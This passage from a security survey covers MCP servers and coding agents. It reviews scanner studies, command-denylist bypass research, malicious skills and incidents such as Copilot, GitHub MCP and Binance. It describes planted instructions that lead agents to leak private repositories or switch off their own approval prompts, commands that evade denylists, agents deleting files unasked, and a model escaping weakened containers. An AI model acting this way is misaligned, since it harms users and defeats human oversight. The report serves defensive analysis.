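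### What the manual check established

Zha and colleagues drew a random sample of 100 servers, balanced by source and programming language, and tried to reproduce all 150 findings for those servers in isolated virtual machines. They ran four other scanners on the same servers:

| Scanner | Single-tool reports confirmed | Multi-tool reports confirmed | Share of all reports confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
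| SCAN-MCP | 105 of 130 | 19 of 20 | 82.67% |
| Language model reading the raw code | 58 of 118 | 6 of 8 | 50.79% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 70 of 191 | No reports | 36.65% |
| Semgrep | 27 of 141 | No reports | 19.15% |
| mcp-scanner | 0 of 2 | No reports | 0% |

Of SCAN-MCP's 150 reports, 124 were confirmed, which is a good result for a scanner. For the 19 confirmed chains of tools, the researchers also called only the last tool, and this never produced the harmful effect, so the combination did matter in those cases. All 19 chains came from only nine servers.

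The 82.67% is a share of reports, so it doesn't measure what share of servers is exploitable. It would be the same whether the 124 confirmed findings came from 20 servers or 90. The total of 27,123 reports doesn't measure that share either, because one server can have many reports and several reports can describe the same flaw. The researchers sorted similar reports into 25,511 groups, but they don't know how many distinct flaws these represent.

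Multiplying the two figures would also give an unreliable estimate of the number of real flaws, because the sample differs from the full collection. The sample had 1.5 reports per server, compared with about 2.7 in the full collection. Servers with at least 50 tools produced 30.9% of all multi-tool reports but none of the 20 in the sample. SCAN-MCP also misses real flaws. With its filters off, it produced 519 reports on the same 100 servers, and the researchers confirmed 168 of them, 44 more than with the filters on.

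A confirmed finding in SCAN-MCP means that a tester who chose the inputs could produce the effect on a local copy of the server. It doesn't establish that a model would call the server with those inputs, or that anyone runs the server where an attacker can influence it. One of the paper's examples is a terminal server that runs any command it receives, which may be what its users wanted. SCAN-MCP doesn't examine chains that span multiple servers, although many users connect several.

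### Tools that read files outside their job

An MCP server on a user's machine usually has the user's own file access, so when the user approves a call to a tool that handles one project, the server can still open a password file elsewhere. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) searched for tools that could be made to do this with hostile arguments.

Huang and colleagues catalogued 21,097 listings from nine registries. Many listings were for remote services, or for servers that were unavailable or wouldn't start, so the researchers could classify the tools of only 4,806 servers, nearly all written in Python or for Node.js. A language model flagged 787 of these (16.4%) as able to use files even though file handling wasn't among their listed functions. The researchers treat this as a rough guide to what deserves a closer look. It isn't a vulnerability rate, since some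 servers have a good reason to save files, such as those that remember a user's notes.

To confirm a flaw, they worked out which folders a tool needed and planted a fake credential outside them. Most candidates then had to pass three tests:

- Without a sandbox, the hostile request returns the fake credential.
- In a sandbox limited to the necessary folders, an ordinary request still works.
- In the same sandbox, the hostile request no longer returns the credential.

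The researchers confirmed 150 cases. In 136 of them, the planted text appeared in the tool's reply. They confirmed the other 14 through other evidence, such as a changed file. They reported 13 further findings to developers, including two flaws in Anthropic's Git server.

The sandbox contained the attack in all 150 cases, but the researchers counted only cases that passed the third test, so this doesn't measure how often sandboxes work. The 150 cases also don't give a rate for public servers, because the researchers picked candidates that would run locally and seemed likely to return file contents. A language model drafted the list of folders each tool needed, and the researchers haven't measured how accurate those lists are. If a list was too narrow, legitimate access could look like a flaw.

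Their scan of source code flagged 10,304 places in 2,818 servers. In 36.4% of those places, the code didn't check the file path at all, while 61.6% matched rules for checks that an attacker might get around. A developer who reviews code only for the presence of a check would miss the larger group. These are also scanner results, and most have not been tested.

### Remote servers without authentication

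For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) contacted servers running on the internet, whereas SCAN-MCP and the file-access study examined copies of software. They found 28,715 candidate addresses through FOFA and Shodan, search engines that index internet-connected machines. They sent each address MCP's opening message and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found that one wasn't an MCP server.

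Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication. Another 30.45% used OAuth, and 29% used a fixed access token or an API key. In a random sample of the unauthenticated servers, most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one was a company's internal customer database, where anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records.

The 40.55% is therefore a fair estimate of what share of reachable servers lack a login, but a poor estimate of what share expose something valuable. Some public servers, such as those that only search published documentation, don't need a login. The survey also counts addresses, and one service may have several. When Zhou and colleagues examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers, they discarded 387 as duplicates. The survey doesn't cover servers inside company networks.

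*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of 414 internet-facing servers, or 91.8%, lacked OAuth. That count includes servers protected by an API key, which the larger survey's 40.55% excludes. About 70% of the servers in the larger survey lacked OAuth, so more than half of the gap between the two figures comes from the difference in definition.

Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 of the OAuth servers. Their software raised 379 alerts, and after checking each by hand they found 325 flaws, with at least one on every server. The most common flaw, on 114 servers, was accepting any return address from a newly registered client, which could send a user's authorization code to an attacker. On 81 servers, a client could leave out PKCE or use a weaker form of it.

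The researchers chose these 119 from servers that supported dynamic registration. The most common flaw can only occur on such servers, so the result is weak evidence about the other 1,310 OAuth servers in the survey. To avoid harming real users, the researchers stopped before any step that would have taken users' data.

### Lists of forbidden commands

Many coding harnesses let users write a denylist, a set of rules that block certain shell commands. The rules match only a command's text, so they can miss a different command that has the same effect. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) measured how often this happens.

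The researchers collected 1,709 denylists, with 13,332 rules, from the settings files of public GitHub projects. Of the denylists, 1,000 were for Claude Code, drawn at random from more than 24,000 projects. The rest were for OpenCode (573) and Codex (136).

Their system, ShellSieve, covers seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, and changing a file's permissions or its owner. A language model reads a command's documentation and suggests how the command might perform one of them. ShellSieve runs the suggestion in a sandbox with a marked test file and checks whether the file was read or changed as predicted. It then compares the results with each denylist. If a list blocks one command but allows another that deletes the same files, ShellSieve labels the list fragile for deletion.

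Between 69.0% and 98.6% of lists were fragile, depending on the operation. Each percentage covers only the lists meant to block that operation, not all 1,709. The percentages are probably underestimates for the test machine, because the language model won't have generated every alternative.

Adding the missing commands is rarely practical. To block reading completely, a list would need 217 more commands on average. Many of these also have ordinary uses, so forbidding them would interfere with the agent's work. Chen and Lin also found a gap in a list that Anthropic built into Claude Code's auto mode. The list names commands that can run arbitrary code, and auto mode sends them to the reviewing model even if the user has a rule allowing them. It left out a standard program with the same ability, which Chen and Lin reported to Anthropic.

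When a fragile list misses a command, the user or a reviewing model may still refuse it, or a sandbox may block its effect. Chen and Lin tested the lists alone and assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent's commands. They also had to infer each list's purpose from its rules, and someone who blocked a single deletion command may have meant only to prevent a common accident, not to stop a determined attacker. Many of the lists may also see little use, since 1,629 of them came from projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars.

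### Reports of lost and leaked files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026; also in Rashidi's survey) starts from reported harm, whereas scans also find weaknesses that have not hurt anyone. The study examined 290 public misuse reports dated February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. Of the 13 harnesses involved, Claude Code (97) and Codex (61) appeared most often.

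The researchers sorted 290 reports into 158 incidents with actual harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its work.

Prompt injection contributed to 21 of the 290 reported cases. In 130, the model did the wrong thing on its own, such as deleting files it was supposed to rename. These figures suggest that most publicly reported damage involved no attacker. They probably understate theft, though, because users notice missing folders sooner than copied passwords.

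The reports also show command filters failing in practice. In 52 of them, a filter judged a command by its text and missed what the command would do to the files. In 77, a rule restricted the harness's built-in file tools, but the agent could bypass it through the shell. In 80, users had turned off approval prompts or automatically accepted them. Among the incidents and attacks with known outcomes, 40% involved data or secrets that nobody could fully recover.

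Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS, their file system with a staging area for an agent's changes, on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, the changes were still in the staging area, pending the user's decision.

Public reports can't show how often agents damage files, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without trouble. Claude Code may rank first only because it has many users who readily file issues on GitHub. People are also more likely to write about a wiped drive than about a small mistake they quickly fixed.

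### Agent skills and the scanners that check them

A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task requires them. Skills spread quickly after Claude Code adopted them in late 2025, and marketplaces soon began scanning them for malicious content. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) examined 238,180 different skills from three marketplaces and GitHub to find out how reliable the scanners' verdicts were.

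The share of skills that a marketplace's scanner flagged ranged from 3.79% to 41.93%. Part of this range comes from differences between marketplaces, but scanners also gave different results for the same skills. Five tools had all examined 27,111 skills from one marketplace. At least one tool flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33.

Scanners usually read a skill by itself, without the repository it came from. A skill that handles passwords, for example, looks less suspicious in a password manager's repository. Holzbauer and colleagues took skills that two scanners had rated as serious risks and had a language model compare each one with its repository. Only 15 of the 2,887 skills (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

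The 0.52% figure is not the share of all skills that are malicious, because the 2,887 cases were sampled from skills that scanners had already flagged. The sample also excluded ClawHub, the marketplace with the highest rates, because its skills aren't linked to a repository. The model read only short extracts from each project, and an attacker could write a convincing project around a malicious skill. Two researchers checked 18 repositories by hand and judged all of them harmless. That is reassuring, but even if one in ten were malicious, a sample of 18 would contain none about 15% of the time.

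False alarms explain much of the gap between flagged and malicious skills. In a test described in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's skill scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. If 100 of the 10,000 skills in a marketplace were malicious, a scanner with those rates would catch about 91 and wrongly flag 5,445, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct. Collections of skills labeled malicious can be unreliable too. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) re-examined 157 skills from one such dataset and confirmed 95 as malicious.

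Scanners also miss skills that deserve attention. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, studied the 65,175 skills listed on ClawHub in June 2026. Two reviewers labelled 180 of them without knowing the scanners' verdicts. Each scanner had flagged between 21.67% and 61.06% of the skills that the reviewers thought someone should examine, though a skill could need examining without being malicious. These percentages are estimates for a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive.

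None of these percentages describes what an ordinary user installs, because a scan of listings counts an abandoned skill the same as a popular one. On ClawHub, the most popular tenth of skills received 46.93% of the downloads. Scans also miss skills that are gone. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), an early survey of 31,132 skills, left out 7,353 whose repositories no longer existed, and malicious skills were probably overrepresented among the missing ones.

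## Vulnerabilities and attacks reported in deployed systems

A scan can flag a weakness in thousands of tools without establishing that anyone has exploited the weakness. Reports on individual cases are more detailed, but they provide evidence of different things. Some describe a flaw that the developer fixed before any known attack. Others describe researchers attacking their own accounts to show that a method works. A smaller number describe attacks on people who hadn't consented. The same flaw can appear in all three kinds of report, for example if criminals learn of it from a demonstration and use it against people who haven't installed the fix.

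Vendors and researchers usually register a confirmed flaw under a CVE number, which identifies it in public databases, and rate its severity with a CVSS score from 0 to 10. A high score doesn't mean anyone has exploited the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a separate catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

Nobody can work out from such reports how often attacks on agents succeed, partly because researchers choose what to examine. In August 2025 the independent researcher Johann Rehberger was publishing one report a day on AI tools vulnerable to prompt injection. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists ten affected products by the middle of the month, including ChatGPT, Cursor and Google's Jules. The cluster reflects his schedule at least as much as any change in the products. There are no reports on products that nobody has examined, and companies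 can't disclose thefts they never notice. As with the public misuse reports, there is also no total number of sessions from which to calculate a rate. A case can establish that a failure is possible and what allowed it, but counting cases can't show which products are safer.

### Claude Code and untrusted projects

When a developer opens a downloaded project in Claude Code, the harness asks whether to trust the folder. The question matters because a project can include its own Claude Code settings. Teams use these settings to share tools and checks, but anyone who can change the project's files can also change the settings. *Caught in the Hook*, a report from the security company Check Point (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), describes three ways a malicious project could exploit them.

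Hooks are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points, such as after every edit. A hook in a malicious project could run as soon as the user accepted the trust dialog. The dialog had mentioned running files "with your permission", so a user could reasonably have expected another prompt before the hook ran. Anthropic responded with a clearer warning.

CVE-2025-59536 was worse because Claude Code could start a project's MCP servers on the user's machine while the trust dialog was still on the screen. A project can list MCP servers for Claude Code to start, and its settings could also approve them in advance. Anthropic changed Claude Code so that no server can start before the user approves it, whatever the project's settings contain.

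CVE-2026-21852 allowed a project to redirect Claude Code's model requests from Anthropic's address to an attacker's. Claude Code sent its first requests, each containing the user's API key, before the user had answered the trust dialog. It now waits for the user to accept the dialog before sending any requests.

The first two flaws would have let an attacker run commands on the user's machine with the user's permissions. The third exposed only a key, but it could also affect the user's teammates, because members of a team can store files in a shared workspace on Anthropic's servers. Donenfeld and Vanunu set up their own workspace and found that someone with one member's key could read, add and delete other members' files.

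Check Point reported no victims. Anthropic fixed the three flaws 36, 19 and 61 days after receiving the reports, all before Check Point published the details in February 2026. Rashidi gives the third flaw a severity score of 7.5 (high), while ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* gives it 5.3 (medium). A company that installs urgent fixes first might have treated the flaw differently depending on which score it used.

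The harness acted on the settings without involving the model, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would have left the user just as exposed. All three fixes still rely on the user to reject a malicious project.

### An agent that could switch off its own approvals

In agent mode, GitHub's Copilot could edit the files of the project it was working on, including an editor settings file in which requests for approval could be turned off. *GitHub Copilot*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, explains that a prompt injection could have the agent change this setting, after which it could run commands on the developer's machine without asking. The approval prompt did not work as a security boundary because the agent could remove it. Rehberger had described a similar weakness in Amp, another coding agent, a few days earlier, and advises security reviewers to check any agent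 for it.

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, registered the flaw as CVE-2025-53773 and released a fix. In its assessment, reproduced in STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025), Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 7.8 and noted that an attack needs some action by the user. The attack had been demonstrated, but Microsoft recorded no exploitation and rated future exploitation as less likely.

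Someone searching the public databases for prompt injection could easily miss this case, because MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-53773*, lists it under command injection, a long-established category for programs that pass unsafe text into a command. That category accurately describes the last step of the attack but leaves out the planted text that led the model to it. Counts based on these categories therefore probably understate the role of prompt injection.

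According to The Stack, GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin tested Copilot Chat in the same editor and also found that outside data could lead the agent to leak information or run code. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted best, but Stepankin could still trick it reliably. He concluded that users had to keep confirming actions for the time being. Newer models would probably do better in the same tests. Protecting the settings file is a more dependable remedy because it works with any model, and the sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex both do this.

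### Langflow and the cost of an open default

Langflow is an open-source program for building agents and workflows. It can also offer those workflows to other AI applications as MCP tools. IBM handles reports of its vulnerabilities and published a bulletin on four of them on October 28, 2026. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) lists them:

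| Flaw | IBM's score | Account needed | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-93680 | 9.8 | No | Get around the login |
| CVE-2026-110186 | 9.8 | No | Run code on the server |
| CVE-2026-110193 | 8.8 | Yes, with few privileges | Have Langflow's built-in assistant produce or submit code that runs system commands |
| CVE-2026-110192 | 6.5 | Yes | Obtain poorly protected credentials |

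IBM says an attacker could exploit one of the flaws through MCP's tool-listing request. Metasploit, a public collection of security testing tools, already includes a test for the login bypass. The test connects to a Langflow server without credentials and lists its tools, but doesn't run any code on it.

The default settings probably contributed. Up to version 1.12.8, Langflow had automatic login turned on by default, which gave anyone who opened it superuser access without a password. The code included a warning that this setting was only for development. IBM attributes one of the four flaws to an incomplete fix to a control on automatic login, but does not say whether a server with the setting turned off is safe. Version 1.13.0, the only remedy IBM offers, turns automatic login off by default and fixes all four flaws. Version 1.12.8 was released the same day but still contains the flaws,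 so administrators who stayed on the 1.12 series could have installed its latest release and remained vulnerable.

Neither of the two critical flaws was in CISA's catalogue at the end of October, but six other Langflow flaws were. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported on September 1 that attackers were using CVE-2026-0768, which lets someone without an account run Python code on the server. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported further attempts on October 18, ten days before IBM's bulletin. Langflow therefore belongs under both fixed flaws and real attacks. Losses are harder to establish, because an attempt may fail and CISA's catalogue doesn't record what attackers took.

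Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026) describes a Langflow flaw, published on December 3, that affects every version from 1.0.0 to 1.13.0. Administrators who upgraded in October therefore had to upgrade again. Langflow could mix up a user's storage with a workflow's, so someone with an account could read or change data without permission. Version 1.13.1 separates the two.

### Data that reached the wrong customer

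Langflow had a related problem with MCP tools because it cached each server's tools under the server's display name alone. According to IBM's *Security Bulletin* on the flaw, if two users of the same installation gave their servers the same name, the second could receive the first one's tool and connection, and with them data from the first user's server. This could happen without either user acting maliciously. The bulletin describes only what could happen, but a mistake with a similar effect affected real customers of Asana, which sells work management software.

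Asana launched an MCP server in May 2025 so that agents could read and update its customers' projects. In early June it discovered a bug in the server that could show one organization's data to the server's users in other organizations. No break-in was involved. Asana took the server offline for nearly two weeks, fixed the bug and notified about 1,000 customers.

A user could have followed all the usual advice on prompt injection and still been affected. The MCP caching rules, which came a year later, cover shared tool lists but not tool call results or a bug in the server's own database queries.

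IBM's *Security Bulletin* on Langflow's other MCP features covers weak checks on commands, logins and file access. Web developers have dealt with all of these problems for decades. They recur in MCP servers because these are new programs, often written quickly, that provide access to valuable accounts.

### The GitHub MCP demonstration

Invariant Labs published the best-known demonstration of an attack on a widely used MCP server in May 2025. Its researchers connected an agent to GitHub's official server, with access to a public and a private repository. They planted an instruction in an issue on the public repository, where anyone can post. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the instruction, collected information from the private repository and published it in the public one.

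GitHub's server worked as its developers intended. The access token allowed the agent to read the private repository and write to the public one, and every call passed the permission check. The user expected the two repositories to be kept separate, but none of the software enforced this. The data belonged to the researchers' own test account, so nobody lost anything.

Invariant Labs therefore argued that GitHub couldn't solve the problem with a patch to its server. It recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session and monitoring its calls. The one-repository limit would have stopped this attack, but it would also hinder a developer who needs the agent to copy a fix from one project to another. That developer would have to decide for each task whether it is safe to give the agent access to both repositories.

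### Coding agents at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026

At Pwn2Own, researchers win money by demonstrating previously unknown flaws in popular products. The organizer, the Zero Day Initiative, added a category for coding agents at its 2026 Berlin event, with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as targets. As Rashidi describes the rules, contestants had to attack through something they controlled, such as a web page, a repository or a media file, while the agent was doing a common coding task. The organizer excluded jailbreaks, model output that didn't cross a security boundary, and attacks that worked only with the agent's permissions turned off.

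Contestants demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. One entry won $40,000 for a single bug in how Codex handled control characters in its input. Two entries succeeded against Cursor. Several attempts on Claude Code and Codex were "collisions", the contest's term for attempts that use flaws already reported to the vendor.

These results are more informative than most demonstrations because the rules were strict. A contestant couldn't win by getting a model to write something offensive or by choosing settings that no careful person would use. The collisions also matter, because they mean that at least two parties found the same flaw independently, and a criminal might have found it too.

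The results don't show which agent is safest, because contestants chose their targets and could prepare in advance. Cursor may have been defeated twice only because more people worked on it. Across all categories, not just coding agents, the event paid $1,298,250 for 47 previously unknown flaws.

### Malicious packages and skills

The package postmark-mcp let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark, but Postmark had not written it. The security company Koi Security reported in September 2025 that the first 15 versions worked as advertised, and that version 1.0.16 secretly sent a copy of every outgoing email to the package's author. The package needed no further access to do this because users had already given it their Postmark credentials to send email. It may have been an attack from the start or become one later.

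Several of the defences covered earlier would have missed this. A hash of the tool's definition would still have matched, because only the code had to change. A container that let the server contact only Postmark would also have allowed the copies, which went through Postmark like all the other mail. Pinning the package to a reviewed version would have worked, as would a gateway outside the package that checked the final list of recipients.

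The developer removed the package from the public registry after Koi Security's report, but it remained on computers where it was already installed. Users had to uninstall it and replace any password or key that had passed through their email. Nobody has published a count of the victims. Koi Security estimated that about 300 organizations were affected, assuming that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. Download counts include downloads by automated systems, so the real number could be much lower.

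Attacks on OpenClaw users were on a larger scale. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that many people run on their own computers, with access to their files and accounts. Users share skills through the ClawHub marketplace. In early 2026, Koi Security examined the 2,857 skills then available and judged 341 of them malicious, 335 of which appeared to come from a single campaign. Their instructions were to install a supposed prerequisite, which was actually software for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency.

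The marketplace let almost anyone publish a skill, and users tended to take a listing as a sign of safety. OpenClaw later began scanning new skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for known malware, though skill scanners have proved unreliable. A campaign can publish hundreds of near-identical skills that few people install, so the 341 listings do not measure the number of victims.

### The Binance theft

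By far the largest loss in any of these cases was at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, where attackers took about $6.3 billion on October 29, 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, a Reuters article on the exchange's own report, describes four stages:

1. In June, an employee who developed Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets.
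2. In September, another engineer interviewed for a job at a company that didn't exist and downloaded malicious code as part of the process.
3. On October 20, the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' computers.
4. Nine days later, they ran a script from one of these computers with credentials stolen from the other.

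The script moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets in four minutes, and the attackers were still taking funds nearly four hours after the first transfer. Binance and others froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets. The exchange says it is repaying its customers. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, adds that the employee in June was trying to install a popular AI coding tool and clicked an advertisement for a fake copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. The headline's claim that the theft happened because employees were "vibe coding", or programming mostly by instructing an AI, goes too far. The employee could have clicked the same advertisement while installing any other software, and Binance had replaced the computer months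 before the theft.

The AI tool used on October 20 was more plausibly part of the cause. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, calls the tool the only new element. The tampered installer, fake recruiter, malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permission to deploy software were all familiar. "None of it required a model," Segal said. Segal also thinks this is the first large incident whose public record raises the question of what attackers can do with a victim's own AI tools.

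Segal's point about novelty is convincing, but it doesn't show how much the tool mattered. The attackers already controlled a computer inside the company and were patient enough to spend months on the operation, so they might have reached the other two without it. It would be useful to know whether the tool gave them access the engineer didn't have, or only let them use the engineer's existing access faster.

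Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, leans towards the first explanation, saying that the theft might be linked to overly broad access granted when the company introduced its internal AI tools, according to InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026). The final technical cause was still unsettled in late November, according to the same article. If Yi He is right, the tool was a confused deputy, meaning that it used its own authority to give whoever was using it access to systems that the engineer's account should not have reached.

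Defences against prompt injection would not have helped much in that case. Someone who controls an employee's computer can type instructions as that employee, so nothing marks them as coming from an outsider. Anthropic's phishing test with Claude Code had the same problem, because the harmful instruction also came from the user. The remaining protections are to limit what the tool can do for any one employee and to have another person or system confirm unusual actions.

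Binance has since rebuilt systems and cancelled the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). It is also reversing permissions that it loosened during the year's adoption of AI, so that staff can see only the information their jobs require, according to *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (EconoTimes, 2026). Three outside security companies will audit the results.

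Segal mainly advises running unfamiliar code only in a disposable virtual machine, which would probably have contained the malicious job assignment. Segal also points out that an employee who was secretly looking for another job has a reason not to report a suspicious interview. Segal doesn't claim this happened at Binance, but the incentive exists at any company and is one more reason public cases are an incomplete sample.

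### Sorting the cases by cause

Several of these cases have more than one cause, so some appear twice in the table.

| Cause | No known victims | Real users affected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software bug | Claude Code's two CVEs; Langflow's October flaws; the Codex bug at Pwn2Own | Earlier Langflow flaws; Asana |
| Excessive permissions | GitHub MCP | Binance, if Yi He is right |
| Untrusted package or download | | postmark-mcp; OpenClaw skills; the first two stages at Binance |
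| Prompt injection | Copilot; GitHub MCP | |

Researchers have shown many times that prompt injection works, but the known losses in these cases came from malicious software, stolen credentials and bugs. Criminals may not need prompt injection while fake installers still work, or victims may not recognize it. An agent tricked into emailing a private file to a stranger leaves a log of normal, permitted calls, which its owner may never check. The study of public misuse reports found prompt injection in a small share of them, but it also counted demonstrations. These cases therefore don't show that prompt injection is a minor risk, and losses from it could appear as attackers gain experience with agents.

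A developer can usually fix an ordinary bug completely once someone reports it, as Anthropic did by changing the order of Claude Code's startup steps. It is harder to find the bugs and get the fixes installed. Some bugs are in software underneath the agent. Rashidi lists one example, CVE-2024-21626, a flaw in the container program runc that let a specially built container reach the host's files. The flaw is older than most agent products, but any sandbox that relied on an unpatched copy of runc was vulnerable too.

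Unlike the other causes, excessive permissions seldom start an attack, but they largely determine how much damage it does. The GitHub agent could leak a private repository only because its access token covered one. Tighter permissions would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because it did its damage using only the access its job required. The decision that mattered for a package like that was whether to install it and accept its updates.

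OpenClaw's malicious skills are hard to place in a single row. The agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions, so installing a package from a hostile author also means accepting the injected text. Checking a skill's code for malware doesn't establish whether its plain-English instructions are safe for an agent to follow.

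## Official guidance and the dispute over who must provide security

An organization that deploys agents has to decide which servers to install, what access to give them and how to detect problems. Three groups of security experts have published advice on these decisions for MCP.

### Three sets of advice

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published the white paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), edited by staff from NVIDIA, Anthropic and Google. It refers to almost 40 threats but numbers only 34. Of these, 19 are conventional, such as stolen credentials, and seven are specific to MCP. The large share of conventional threats fits the cases in deployed systems, where such problems caused most of the known losses.

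The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) for organizations that use MCP in sensitive or production systems. The NSA thinks MCP spread faster than its security model developed.

OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its list of web application risks, has a similar list for MCP. The *MCP Top 10*, which is still in beta, ranks exposed credentials first, tool poisoning third and prompt injection sixth. OWASP gives no data to support the order, so the ranking doesn't show how common or damaging each risk is.

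Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) wrote in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did not yet cover MCP threats in detail.

| Topic | NSA | Coalition for Secure AI | Related risk in OWASP's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Log who made each call; sign sensitive messages | Trace each request from the user through every server to the tool | Weak authentication and authorization (7th) |
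| Least privilege | Deny servers the files and networks they don't need | Remove unneeded scopes; give each tool one clear purpose | Permissions that grow over time (2nd) |
| Sandboxing | Isolate each tool with the operating system's controls | Sandbox servers that use the host or run model-written code; don't rely on containers alone | Command injection (5th) |
| Approved servers | Prefer maintained projects; audit code; keep an inventory | Allow only reviewed servers; pin and verify packages | Supply-chain attacks (4th); unapproved servers (9th) |
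| Gateways | Filter outgoing traffic; use MCP-aware proxies with caution | Use a gateway to centralize logging | No separate entry |
| Logs | Record tools, arguments, identities and, if feasible, hashes of results | Record tools, arguments and the prompt behind each call | Missing logs (8th) |

The NSA and the coalition differ somewhat on where to run a server. For private data, the NSA always prefers a local server, to reduce the risk of a leak. The coalition warns that a local server usually has the user's privileges. For access to a service such as GitHub, it recommends the server GitHub hosts over one from a third party. The two positions are compatible in that case, because GitHub already has the data.

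The coalition also says organizations "must" run MCP servers and clients in trusted execution environments, which use hardware to protect a program even from the machine's administrator. This is a demanding requirement for someone running a calendar server on a laptop, and the coalition concedes that it doesn't help against flaws in the protected program itself.

Both documents are older than the July 2026 revision of MCP. The coalition recommends dynamic registration for clients that can't register in advance, but MCP has since deprecated it. Some of the NSA's warnings are about sessions, which the revision removed.

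### How much of the advice rests on measurements

The NSA and the coalition rely on incidents, published research and expert judgment. Neither reports testing whether following its advice reduces attacks. The NSA's evidence is also uneven. Some of its examples of "real-world" problems are researchers' demonstrations with GitHub and WhatsApp servers, and one paper it cites, *Breaking the Protocol*, reports analysing a version of MCP that never existed.

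Other researchers' experiments support some of the recommendations, least privilege most strongly. Liu's permission systems and Portico blocked the violations they were built to stop, although agents completed fewer tasks with them. The warning about containers also has some support, since Claude Mythos Preview escaped from deliberately weakened ones. The NSA tells organizations to scan their networks for servers that don't require a login. Zhou and colleagues found many such servers on the internet, so a scan may well find some, but their finding doesn't measure how many attacks scanning would prevent.

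The evidence for scanning text is weaker. The NSA recommends checking tool outputs for forbidden keywords and hidden instructions. When Shaikh and Montaruli tried a similar check on tool descriptions, it missed more than half of their attack scenarios.

For organizations that can't accept the risk of a dangerous tool call, the coalition suggests settings that stop ordinary users from turning off approval prompts. This advice is hard to reconcile with its warning about approval fatigue. Claude Code users approved nearly all of their prompts, so compulsory prompts may add little protection unless they are rare.

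The argument for lists of approved servers rests mainly on judgment. The postmark-mcp case showed that a list needs to name exact versions, and following the coalition's advice to pin packages would achieve this. The main reason to keep logs is that nobody can investigate an incident without them. Logs don't stop an attack, and the experiments on permission systems did not measure how often staff notice one in the logs.

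### What a gateway can see

With a gateway, a company can write a rule once instead of repeating it in every harness. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a gateway that limits the rate of calls, checks for approval, scans replies and compares each tool's schema with a stored version. If any component fails, the gateway must refuse the call.

A gateway can check only the traffic that passes through it. A local MCP server normally exchanges messages directly with the harness, and a coding agent's shell commands don't use MCP. After forwarding a call, the gateway can't observe what a remote server does with the data.

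The gateway also usually receives a tool's name and arguments without the conversation that led to them, so it can't check whether the user wanted the call. The coalition recommends a gateway partly so that each component doesn't need its own logging, but it also wants the log to include the prompt behind each call. Since the gateway normally doesn't have that prompt, a company would also need logs from the harness, which does.

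The NSA describes MCP-aware proxies as limited and still maturing, and advises particular caution with sensitive data. Kale (2026), who has spent two years building agent systems with MCP, adds in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that network monitoring tools can't see some of the attack surfaces created by the July revision.

A gateway also brings new responsibilities. If it holds the credentials for every service, an attacker who breaks into it may gain access to all of them. The coalition gives the same warning about MCP servers that store many credentials. Logs of every argument will contain customers' data, so they need protection. The gateway must also keep users' data separate, which Asana's MCP server failed to do. If the gateway refuses calls whenever something goes wrong, as Microsoft specifies, one fault could stop every agent in the company.

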